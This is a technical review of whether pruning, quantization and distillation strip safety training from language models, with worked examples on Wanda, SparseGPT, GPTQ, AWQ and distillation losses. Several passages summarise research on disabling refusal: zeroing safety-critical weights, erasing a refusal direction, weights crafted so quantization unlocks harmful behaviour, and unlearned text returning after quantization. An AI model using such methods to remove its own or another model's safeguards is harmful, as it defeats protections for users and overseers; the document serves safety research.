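# Whether compression and distillation remove the parts of a language model that keep it safe

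## Compression, safety training and the parts of a model that carry it

Model compression means making a trained model smaller or reducing the computation it needs to run. *Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that developers compress large language models before deployment because the models have billions of parameters, can take up hundreds of gigabytes of memory and respond slowly. Most chat models are also trained to decline harmful requests, and researchers disagree about whether they still do so after compression.

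A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets. A model labelled "8B" has about eight billion of them. The model splits input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Many small open models have 28 or 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their results to each token's list. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every prompt while the weights stay the same. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

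### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero, or removes whole neurons, layers or "experts" (sub-networks that some models switch between). The share removed is called the sparsity. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression techniques, reports that removing whole blocks makes a model faster on ordinary hardware but badly hurts its quality, so pruning scattered weights has become more common.

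Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes the usual reduction as going from 16 or 32 bits to 8, 4 or even 2. For a model with 70 billion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Using fewer bits means rounding the weights, which changes nearly all of them slightly, whereas simple pruning removes some weights and leaves the others unchanged.

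Distillation trains a smaller student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single correct token would. Developers often prune a model to get a compact student, then train the student with the original model as its teacher.

Pruning methods must choose what to remove, and many quantization methods must choose which weights to store more carefully. They usually do this by running a small text sample, the calibration data, through the model, recording the activations, and computing an importance score for each weight. The sample is usually general text. For example, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed the standard recipe for AWQ, a quantization method,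 and calibrated it on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Such scores are label-free, meaning that nothing marks which inputs or outputs concern safety. Safety-aware selection adds that information.

Developers then check the result, most often by measuring its perplexity, or how badly it predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Von Rad and colleagues note that much of the compression literature relies on perplexity on Wikipedia text and multiple-choice tests of knowledge. A model can do well on both without having to refuse a request.

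### Safety training and its measures

Pretraining on large text collections teaches a model language and general knowledge. Developers then commonly fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers, and after that on human preferences between answers (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*). These later stages largely determine whether and when the model refuses a request (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment*). Safety training can use little data. RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models studied in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples: some 10,000 plainly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks, which are requests worded or disguised to get past a model's refusals.

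The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils, often after an attacker has disguised them. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. Researchers also have to measure this, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how researchers define success. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, count an attack as successful when the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The attack success rate is then 100% minus the refusal rate, and gibberish, which heavy compression can produce, counts as a success. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found phrase matching unreliable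 for detecting real jailbreaks and instead used a classifier trained to detect harmful content.

### Where researchers have looked for safety inside a model

"Safety-relevant structure" can mean individual weights, neurons, a direction in the activations, or features. Each has its own method of search.

Wei and colleagues scored every weight in Llama-2 chat models twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions with anything about safety filtered out. They then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for general use, about 3% of the total. Setting these weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while the models' scores on general tasks held up fairly well.

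Zong and colleagues transplanted weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. The recipient refused 27 of 30 harmful requests from a standard test set when given the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B, and 10 when given its attention weights. The MLP transplant also made the recipient refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, so in this model good and bad refusals seem to depend on much the same weights. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but MLP weights also outperformed attention weights in a second pair of models.

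In most of this work, a neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. Chen and colleagues ran the same text through a model before and after safety training and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed. To test whether the top-ranked neurons mattered, they had the model from before safety training write answers while they overwrote those neurons' activations, token by token, with values from the safety-trained model. Overwriting about 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total depending on the model, recovered over 90% of the safety that training had added. Overwriting the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. More recently, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used optimization to learn an on-off switch for each component. They found a circuit of 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons whose removal raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%.

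There is good reason to doubt that these small percentages represent a compact safety module, which compression could hit or miss. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reran four published search methods, using ten different sets of harmful requests for three of them. If a model had one fixed safety region, each method should have found the same region every time. They measured overlap as the number of parts found in all ten runs divided by the number found in any, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the methods that pick out weights or neurons, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 once they excluded the parts that also matter for general use. They could not reproduce the fourth method, which looks for whole layers. Removing a set of weights may therefore be enough to break refusal even if those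 weights are not the only ones responsible for it.

The refusal direction is a property of activations instead of weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the activations just before it began its answer. They averaged each group and subtracted:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

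Every layer and token position yields a candidate direction r. The researchers kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added. To erase it, they subtracted from each activation x its component along r, x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this single direction led the models to answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

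Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. The directions were related but distinct, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), but steering the model along any of them increased refusals and over-refusals in much the same way.

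Features are a finer unit. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to apparently unrelated inputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a likely reason, called superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate these features. Its encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many active entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the layer's activations, and that direction is a feature.

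Training an SAE requires only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses, so researchers still have to work out which features concern refusal. Yeo and colleagues shortlisted the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, estimated how much each one affected the model's answer, and kept the top 20 for each prompt. Reversing those features made two chat models comply with harmful requests. They also found that the features for recognizing harm are separate from the features for refusing, and that the harm features help activate the refusal features. In principle, then, a damaged model could still recognize a harmful request but be less likely to refuse it.

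### What compressed image classifiers forgot

Researchers were concerned about hidden losses from compression before chat models existed. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google reported that pruned image classifiers kept nearly all their average accuracy but did disproportionately worse on a small set of rare or atypical images. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues tested whether the damage falls on particular groups of people. They trained a standard image network to tell whether the celebrities in a large photo collection were blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and blond women made up 14%. The researchers trained 30 models at each of six levels of pruning, from 30% to 99%, and also tested two kinds of 8-bit quantization.

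Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the models wrongly classified men as blond rose by 49.54% relative to the unpruned models, compared with 6.32% for women. However, the men's rate started at just 0.93%, so the rise is about half a percentage point, and total error grew by roughly a quarter for both sexes. The imbalance is clearer in narrower groups, where total error rose by 49% for older men and by 8% for young men.

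Hooker and colleagues also collected the images on which the compressed models' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed models. Pruning 30% of the weights changed the answer on 555 images, though average accuracy stayed the same, and 8-bit quantization changed it on about 400. The uncompressed models got only about half of these images right, so compression seems to have changed answers that were already unreliable.

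The basic finding has held up in later work. *Compress and Compare* (2024) returned to the same blond-hair task and again found many images whose predicted label changed after compression. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), which studies detectors of network intrusions, treats pruning's harm to rare classes as established. Compression might affect refusal in language models in a similar way, since harmful requests are rare in general text and refusal is added late in training. The parallel is limited, however, because a well-trained chat model refuses a blatantly harmful request with confidence, which makes such a request quite unlike a borderline photograph.

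### Behaviour, structure and the selection rule

For language models, the worry raises three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the compressed model loses safe behaviour and fulfils harmful requests that the original declined. Researchers can test this by giving both models the same requests.

Testing whether compression has removed internal structure requires examining the model's internals. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to run the same text through the original and compressed models, read both with the same unchanged SAE, and measure how closely each feature's activity in one model tracks its activity in the other. The result can differ from that of behavioural tests. A refusal direction might survive with too little activity along it to trigger a refusal, or some features might vanish while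 others do the same job.

The rule for selecting which weights to remove is responsible for a loss of safety only if a different selection, at the same level of compression, would have kept more of it. If every way of removing half the weights eliminates the same refusals, the loss is due to the amount removed. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (2026) examines theoretically when a score that pools all inputs together lacks the information to pick the removal that is best for the worst-affected group.

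There are three views on how compression affects safety. The first is that compression removes safety without warning, since von Rad and colleagues conclude that a model can lose its safety while keeping its performance. The second is that ordinary compression leaves safety intact or even improves it. Its supporters can cite Wei and colleagues, who made Llama-2 models slightly harder to jailbreak by removing the parts least important for safety. The third is that the safety structure survives compression but works less well. This view draws on Chhabra and Khalili's finding that a single direction still governs refusal in compressed models.

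## How pruning, quantization and distillation choose what to keep

Nearly all of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, and most pruning and quantization methods compress these layers one at a time. A linear layer takes a list of input activations and computes each output as a weighted sum:

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

Here x_j is input number j, y_i is output number i, and W_ij is the weight that connects them. The usual aim is to keep the layer's outputs on the calibration data close to what they were before compression. The layer error measures how far they have moved:

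E = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

W is the table of original weights, Ŵ is the compressed version, and X holds the recorded inputs, with one column per calibration token. The notation ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. This error does not measure changes in the model's final answer, so a change that turns a refusal into compliance counts the same as any other change of equal size.

An ideal pruning method would find the set of weights whose removal gives the lowest error after the remaining weights are optimally adjusted. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT* that this problem is NP-hard. In practice, that rules out an exact solution for large layers, so every pruning rule below is approximate.

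### Weight size, and weight size times input size

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its size, S_ij = |W_ij|, and removes the smallest, without using any data. It works well on image classifiers but fails on large language models. When Frantar and Alistarh used it to remove half the weights of OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

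The likely reason is that the inputs differ enormously in size. In models above roughly six billion parameters, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight attached to one of them can have a large effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Wanda, which multiplies the two sizes:

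S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values across all calibration tokens. Wanda then compares only weights that feed the same output, and removes the same share of each output's weights. The surviving weights keep their values. After pruning one layer, Wanda runs the calibration text through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next.

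LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven standard tasks before pruning. After half its weights were removed, it averaged 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text.

### A worked example

Suppose two weights, A and B, feed the same output, and Wanda has to remove one of them. Weight A is 0.8. Its input has a root-mean-square size of 0.5 on ordinary text and 4 on harmful requests. Weight B is 0.3, and its input has size 3 on both. (The norm is the root-mean-square size times the square root of the number of tokens. That factor is the same for every input, so the ranking does not depend on it.)

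| Calibration text | Score of A | Score of B | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 | A |
| Harmful requests | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 | B |

The squares of these scores give the average squared change in the output when a weight is removed. Removing A produces a change of only 0.16 on ordinary text but 10.24 on harmful requests, while removing B produces a change of 0.81 on each. When calibrated on ordinary text, Wanda therefore removes A, which by this measure does almost 13 times as much damage on harmful requests as removing B.

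Now let harmful requests make up a share p of the calibration tokens. The mean square of A's input becomes

(1 − p) × 0.5² + p × 4² = 0.25 + 15.75p

and Wanda keeps A when

0.8 × √(0.25 + 15.75p) > 0.90

Dividing by 0.8 and squaring gives 0.25 + 15.75p > 1.2656, so p must exceed 1.0156 / 15.75 = 0.0645, or about 6.5% of tokens. The common recipe of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each has 262,144 tokens, so reaching the threshold would take about 16,900 tokens of harmful requests, or some 845 requests of 20 tokens each. A random sample of web pages is unlikely to contain that many.

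These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how many real weights behave like A. The underlying problem is general, though. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* writes the damage that removing weight u does to a group of texts g as

e_ug = w_u² · n_g(u)²

where w_u is the weight and n_g(u)² is the mean square of its input on that group's texts. Take four groups and two weights, one with damages of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and the other with 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, so a score that pools all the text ranks them equally, although the worst-hit group suffers four times as much in one case. Scoring each group separately would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to sort the texts into groups.

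### SparseGPT and compensation

Wanda leaves the remaining weights alone. SparseGPT adjusts them to make up for each removal, and its score is the error that remains after the adjustment. It relies on a table H = XXᵀ, whose entry for inputs j and k is the sum of x_j·x_k over the calibration tokens. The entry is large when the two inputs tend to be active together. For weight w_m, the remaining error ε_m and the adjustment δ to the other weights of the same output are

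ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · H⁻¹_:,m

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, [H⁻¹]_mm is its mth diagonal entry, and H⁻¹_:,m is its mth column. The score is second-order because H contains, up to a constant factor, the second derivatives of the layer error. SparseGPT works through the layer in blocks of 128 columns, removes the weights with the lowest ε in each block and updates the weights it has not yet reached. If no two inputs are correlated, ε_m becomes w_m²·‖X_m‖², which is the square of the Wanda score and gives the same ranking.

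An example with two inputs shows how SparseGPT's compensation can reduce error on the calibration text but increase it elsewhere. Each input has mean square 1, and their correlation on the calibration text is 0.9. Removing the first weight, w, without adjusting the second causes a mean squared output error of w². SparseGPT adds 0.9w to the second weight, which reduces the error to (1 − 0.9²)w² = 0.19w². But if the inputs are uncorrelated on harmful requests, the error there is (1 + 0.9²)w² = 1.81w², more than without the adjustment. The compensation depends on correlations in the calibration text, which may not hold for other text.

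Experiments with languages suggest that what pruning keeps does depend on the calibration text. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, using calibration text in one language at a time. Before pruning, the model's perplexity on Arabic text was 13.7. Pruning with Wanda raised it to 30.1 with Arabic calibration text and 44.5 with English. SparseGPT raised it to 19.1 and 39.8 respectively, a wider gap. However, calibrating in the target language did not reliably improve results on tasks in that language. By analogy, calibrating on harmful requests might keep a model fluent on such text without preserving its judgement about it.

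Frantar and Alistarh also calibrated on 128 segments of C4. They stressed that their method used no task-specific data, which they saw as an advantage because it kept the tests of general ability fair.

### Scores based on gradients

Wanda and SparseGPT look no further than a layer's output. Gradient scores estimate how much a weight affects the model's final loss. In *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018), each weight w_j has an imaginary switch c_j, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone. The score comes from how fast the loss L changes as the switch begins to close:

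g_j = ∂L/∂c_j = w_j · ∂L/∂w_j

s_j = |g_j| / (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_m|)

∂L/∂w_j is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and m is the number of weights. The division only rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all weights. Lee and colleagues designed SNIP for untrained image classifiers, but the same score also works on trained networks, as in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022).

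The loss compares a language model's predictions with a target, normally the next token of the text. General web text therefore provides a target for every token but gives the method no information about safety. If the text instead consists of harmful requests followed by refusals, a high score means that a weight matters for refusing. Wei and colleagues used pairs of this kind to search for safety weights.

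Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *High-Fidelity Pruning for Large Language Models*, do without the target. Their method, HFPrune, removes whole neurons from the MLPs. For each calibration text x it computes the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

C(x) = −Σ_v p_v(x) · log₂ p_v(x)

Here p_v(x) is the probability of token v, and Σ_v means the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary. The importance of neuron i is then

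I_i = average over x of |h_i(x) · ∂C(x)/∂h_i(x)|

where h_i(x) is the neuron's activation. The product approximates how much the entropy would change if the neuron were silent. HFPrune takes the absolute value for each text before averaging, so a neuron that raises entropy on some texts and lowers it on others still scores highly. SNIP averages first, and opposite effects can cancel.

Zhu and colleagues call this criterion label-free and argue that it protects the model's whole distribution of predictions. But entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are, not on which tokens have them. If a model is equally likely to begin its answer with a refusal or with compliance, moving a little probability from one to the other leaves the entropy unchanged to first order, so a neuron that causes this shift gets no importance for it. When the model strongly favours refusal, the same shift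 does change the entropy and therefore the neuron's score, so the weakness affects borderline requests most.

HFPrune averages its scores over 43,128 sequences from C4. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune the pruned model on instructions and answers generated by GPT-3.5. After this fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B with 20% of its parameters removed averaged 59.0% on ten tests, slightly above the original's 58.3%. Fine-tuning after pruning can also make the model more or less safe, in addition to any change from the pruning itself.

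### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few of the experts in a layer. A pruning method can score an expert by how often the router picks it, by how large its output is, or by both:

S_e = average over tokens of r_e(x) · ‖f_e(x)‖

Here r_e(x) is the weight the router gives expert e for token x (zero if the router does not pick e), and f_e(x) is the expert's output. Most such scores pool all the calibration tokens, according to *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, although some methods rank experts by their use in a chosen domain. An expert active mainly on harmful requests would score low on general text for the same reason as weight A. It would also be easy to notice, because the router's choices show which texts use which expert.

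### Rounding weights

Quantization rules decide where the rounding errors fall. Round-to-nearest is the simplest. In the version used in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, all the weights that feed one output share a step size s:

s = max|W| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Ŵ = s · round(W/s)

where b is the number of bits and max|W| is the largest weight in the group. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. Coarse rounding thus also prunes the smallest weights. The rule uses no data, so developers can apply it without any calibration text.

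GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, adds compensation of the same kind as SparseGPT's. It rounds the weights in a fixed order and, after rounding weight w_q, adjusts those it has not yet rounded:

δ = −((w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹_:,q

quant(w_q) is the rounded value, and H = 2XXᵀ covers only the inputs whose weights GPTQ has still to fix, including w_q. Setting quant(w_q) to zero gives SparseGPT's formula for removing a weight. The compensation matters most when bits are few. At 3 bits, OPT-175B had a perplexity of about 7,300 with round-to-nearest and 8.68 with GPTQ, compared with 8.34 before compression. GPTQ too takes its H from 128 segments of C4. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only standard accuracy measures and called for a thorough study of other effects, bias in particular.

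AWQ protects selected weights from rounding error. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in *AWQ*, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the input channels (all the weights attached to one input) at full precision. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Choosing channels at random did not help.

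Mixing precisions is awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor s before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor (s here is a scale, not the step size). In the example above, 0.34 rounds to 0.3, an error of 0.04. Doubled to 0.68, it rounds to 0.7, which counts as 0.35 once the input is halved, an error of 0.01. On average, doubling halves the error as long as the step size stays the same. A larger factor eventually stretches the step size and hurts the other weights. AWQ therefore sets each input's factor to

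s_j = a_j^α

where a_j is the average size of input j on the calibration data. It tries 20 values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that leaves the layer's outputs closest to the originals.

AWQ depends less than GPTQ on which calibration text is used, because it takes little more than averages from that text. Lin and colleagues calibrated OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested it on both. Compared with calibrating on the same kind of text as the test, calibrating on the other kind raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points under GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 under AWQ. This is reassuring if the calibration text contains no harmful requests, but it also suggests that adding some would change AWQ's result less than GPTQ's.

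### The distillation loss

Distillation has no importance score. Training can change every weight of the student, and what the student keeps depends on the loss and on the texts that the loss covers. The standard form comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A model first computes a raw score z_v, called a logit, for each possible token v, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

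p_v = exp(z_v/T) / Σ_u exp(z_u/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, which makes the teacher's small probabilities count for more in training. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is

L = average over contexts of Σ_v p_v · log(p_v/q_v)

This loss is the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the teacher and student agree exactly. A context is all the text before the token the models must predict. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ_v p_v · log q_v. The two losses differ only by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change when the texts are fixed.

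Classic distillation takes its contexts from a fixed dataset, which needs no labels because the teacher supplies the targets. In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and the two models are compared at every token of those answers. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), developers increasingly use this method because the student trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue. It usually relies on the reverse KL divergence, Σ_v q_v · log(q_v/p_v), which weights each log ratio by the student's probability q_v.

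*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL penalizes it for producing what the teacher considers unlikely, and largely ignores teacher answers that the student never produces. Suppose the teacher refuses a borderline request half the time and the student refuses it 0.1% of the time. If refusal and compliance are each a single token, the forward loss is about 2.76 and the reverse loss about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the teacher instead refuses 95% of the time, both losses are large, at about 6.4 and 3.0.

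Distillation leaves out even more when the loss covers only some of the possible tokens, a common way to save computation. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), the loss covers only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position. If the first word of a refusal is not among them, the loss at that position does not directly increase that word's probability.

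Either divergence is averaged over texts or prompts the developer chooses. If these include no harmful requests, the loss never compares the teacher and student on one. The student may still learn some of the behaviour that the examples leave out. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits without showing the student any 3s, and the student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. Most of these errors came from a single badly set number that biased the student against answering "3". After the researchers corrected it, the student recognized 98.6% of the threes. However, they chose the correction using the test set, and a harmful request may have less in common with ordinary text than a 3 has with other digits, which share its strokes.

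### What "label-free" means

Zhu and colleagues call HFPrune label-free because it needs no correct next token. For questions about safety, a label is only something that marks what concerns safety. SNIP run on web text is label-free in this sense, even though every token has a target. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* describes one of its measures as label-free because it compares the original and pruned models' predictions without using correct answers. But it computes that measure separately for each group of texts, so if one group consists of safety texts, someone must have labeled them as such.

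Calibration data can include safety text without including labels. If a developer mixes harmful requests into Wanda's sample, Wanda keeps weight A once the requests exceed 6.5% of tokens. The formula is unchanged and still uses no labels, but the developer's choice of text makes the selection account for safety. The usual recipes use no labels and don't deliberately add safety text, although a web sample may contain a little by chance.

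| Rule | What it uses | Where a safety signal could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | Weights only | A list of weights to spare |
| Wanda | Size of each input | Harmful requests in the sample, or a separate score for them |
| SparseGPT, GPTQ | Inputs and their correlations | Harmful requests in the sample, or extra weight on their tokens in the layer error |
| SNIP | Text, targets and gradients | Refusals as targets |
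| HFPrune | Text, predictions and gradients | Harmful requests in the sample, a measure of refusal in place of entropy, or the later fine-tuning |
| Expert scores | Router choices and expert outputs | A separate count for harmful requests |
| Round-to-nearest | Weights only | More bits for chosen weights |
| AWQ | Average input sizes and layer outputs | Harmful requests in the sample, or the choice of channels to protect |
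| Distillation | Texts or prompts, and the teacher's probabilities | Harmful prompts, a teacher that refuses them, or an extra term in the loss |

A safety signal does not require text about safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on 128 unlabelled samples of Wikipedia text and takes its signal from the difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the pretrained model it came from.

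## The case that compression removes safety without warning

Developers add safety training after pretraining, and on this view it changes the weights only slightly. Compression then keeps the weights, or each layer's outputs on ordinary text, close to the originals on average. That objective doesn't protect a small change that matters for only a few requests. If developers test only the compressed model's quality, they won't notice that it now answers requests it used to refuse.

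Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, make the first part of this argument about quantization. They describe the weight changes from later training as small but essential to behaviour, and argue that the usual quantization objectives treat them as noise to smooth out. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, focuses on testing and describes a shortcut in which developers screen a quantized model for quality first and test its safety later, if at all. The worry about testing could be right even if the explanation about small weight changes is wrong, because it requires only that quantization sometimes reduces safety without a matching loss of quality.

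### The rounding argument

In the earlier 4-bit example, the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and the step is 0.1. Suppose safety training moved one weight in that group from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the stored weight is the same as it would be without safety training. With 8 bits, the step is 0.7 / 127, or about 0.0055. The old value rounds to 58 steps (0.320) and the new one to 62 steps (0.342), so the change survives.

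If the same thing happened to most weights, the 4-bit model would be almost identical to a 4-bit copy of the model from before safety training. It would still write fluently and answer factual questions, since that earlier model could do both. This would explain why quality tests don't detect the loss of safety training.

However, other weights behave differently. A weight that moved from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses the rounding boundary at 0.35, so its stored value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, five times the original change. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.02 carries a fifth of them across, and each of those moves by a full step of 0.1. The average change is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, exactly what it was before rounding. For any change d smaller than the step Δ:

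share of weights that cross = d/Δ

average change after rounding = (d/Δ) × Δ = d

variance of the change after rounding = d(Δ − d)

With d = 0.02 and Δ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.04, twice the size of the change. A single rounded weight is therefore an unreliable measure of how training changed it, but a layer's output adds up thousands of weights. Suppose 4,096 weights feed one output, every input is 1, and training raised every weight by 0.02. Training then raises the output by 81.9 before rounding. After rounding, the increase is still 81.9 on average, with a typical error of √4,096 × 0.04 = 2.6, or about 3%.

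Rounding preserves smaller changes less reliably. If training raised each weight by only 0.0001, about four of the 4,096 would cross a rounding boundary. The output would still rise by 0.41 on average, but the typical error would be 0.20, about half of the rise. With the 8-bit step, the error falls to about 11% of the rise. Real changes vary in size and sign, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the rounding argument does not by itself prove removal. Rounding adds noise to the changes from training, and the noise matters most when the changes are tiny and the steps are wide.

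Small changes do vanish together in one case, when the original weights already sit on the rounding grid. Yu and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which a base weight of 5.0 becomes 5.3 after fine-tuning and rounding to whole numbers returns it to 5. If the base weight had been 5.3, the same increase would have produced 5.6, which rounds to 6.

Their experiment may be of this kind too. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on conversations in a distinctive style, then stored it in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Fine-tuning raised the model's style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2. Simple rounding in blocks of weights cut the style score to 1.081, while the score for general ability rose from 1.438 to 1.491. When they chose the scale factor that minimized rounding error, the style score fell to as little as 0.260, close to its level before fine-tuning.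 When they instead chose the scale factor that best preserved the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each weight, the style score recovered to 1.718.

All of these versions used 8 bits, so the choice of scale factor caused the difference. This is the clearest demonstration that minimizing rounding error can undo later training without hurting general scores. But DeepSeek's developers had released the original weights in FP8, and the search for the smallest error may have recovered the FP8 grid. A model released in 16 bits has no such grid with steps as wide as those of 4-bit quantization. The experiment also measured style, so it does not show that refusal is equally easy to round away.

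An attacker can choose a model's weights so that compression removes its safe behaviour. As Kadadekar notes, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that quantization can activate harmful behaviour that the full-precision model suppresses. Ordinary developers, however, do not choose their weights to cause this.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Machine unlearning is a harder test of the rounding argument. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular texts, such as copyrighted books, without affecting anything else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that three popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the training of Llama 3 8B. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so an unlearned model's weights stay very close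 to the original's.

The researchers took models trained on BBC news articles or on the Harry Potter novels, applied six unlearning methods, and quantized the results. With the methods designed to also keep the model useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

One method's scores on the novels show how complete the return can be. The scores measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

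| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| The same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

The model that had never seen the novels did not improve at 4 bits, so quantization was not adding the knowledge. The unlearned model's score on related material it was supposed to remember also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the 4-bit original's 50.5. Random damage would be unlikely to raise the scores on both the forgotten and the retained material to near the original model's. Calibrating the quantization did not prevent the recovery either. On the news articles, the model unlearned with the same method scored 14.1 at full precision, 33.7 after AWQ and 33.2 after GPTQ, while the 4-bit original scored 34.2.

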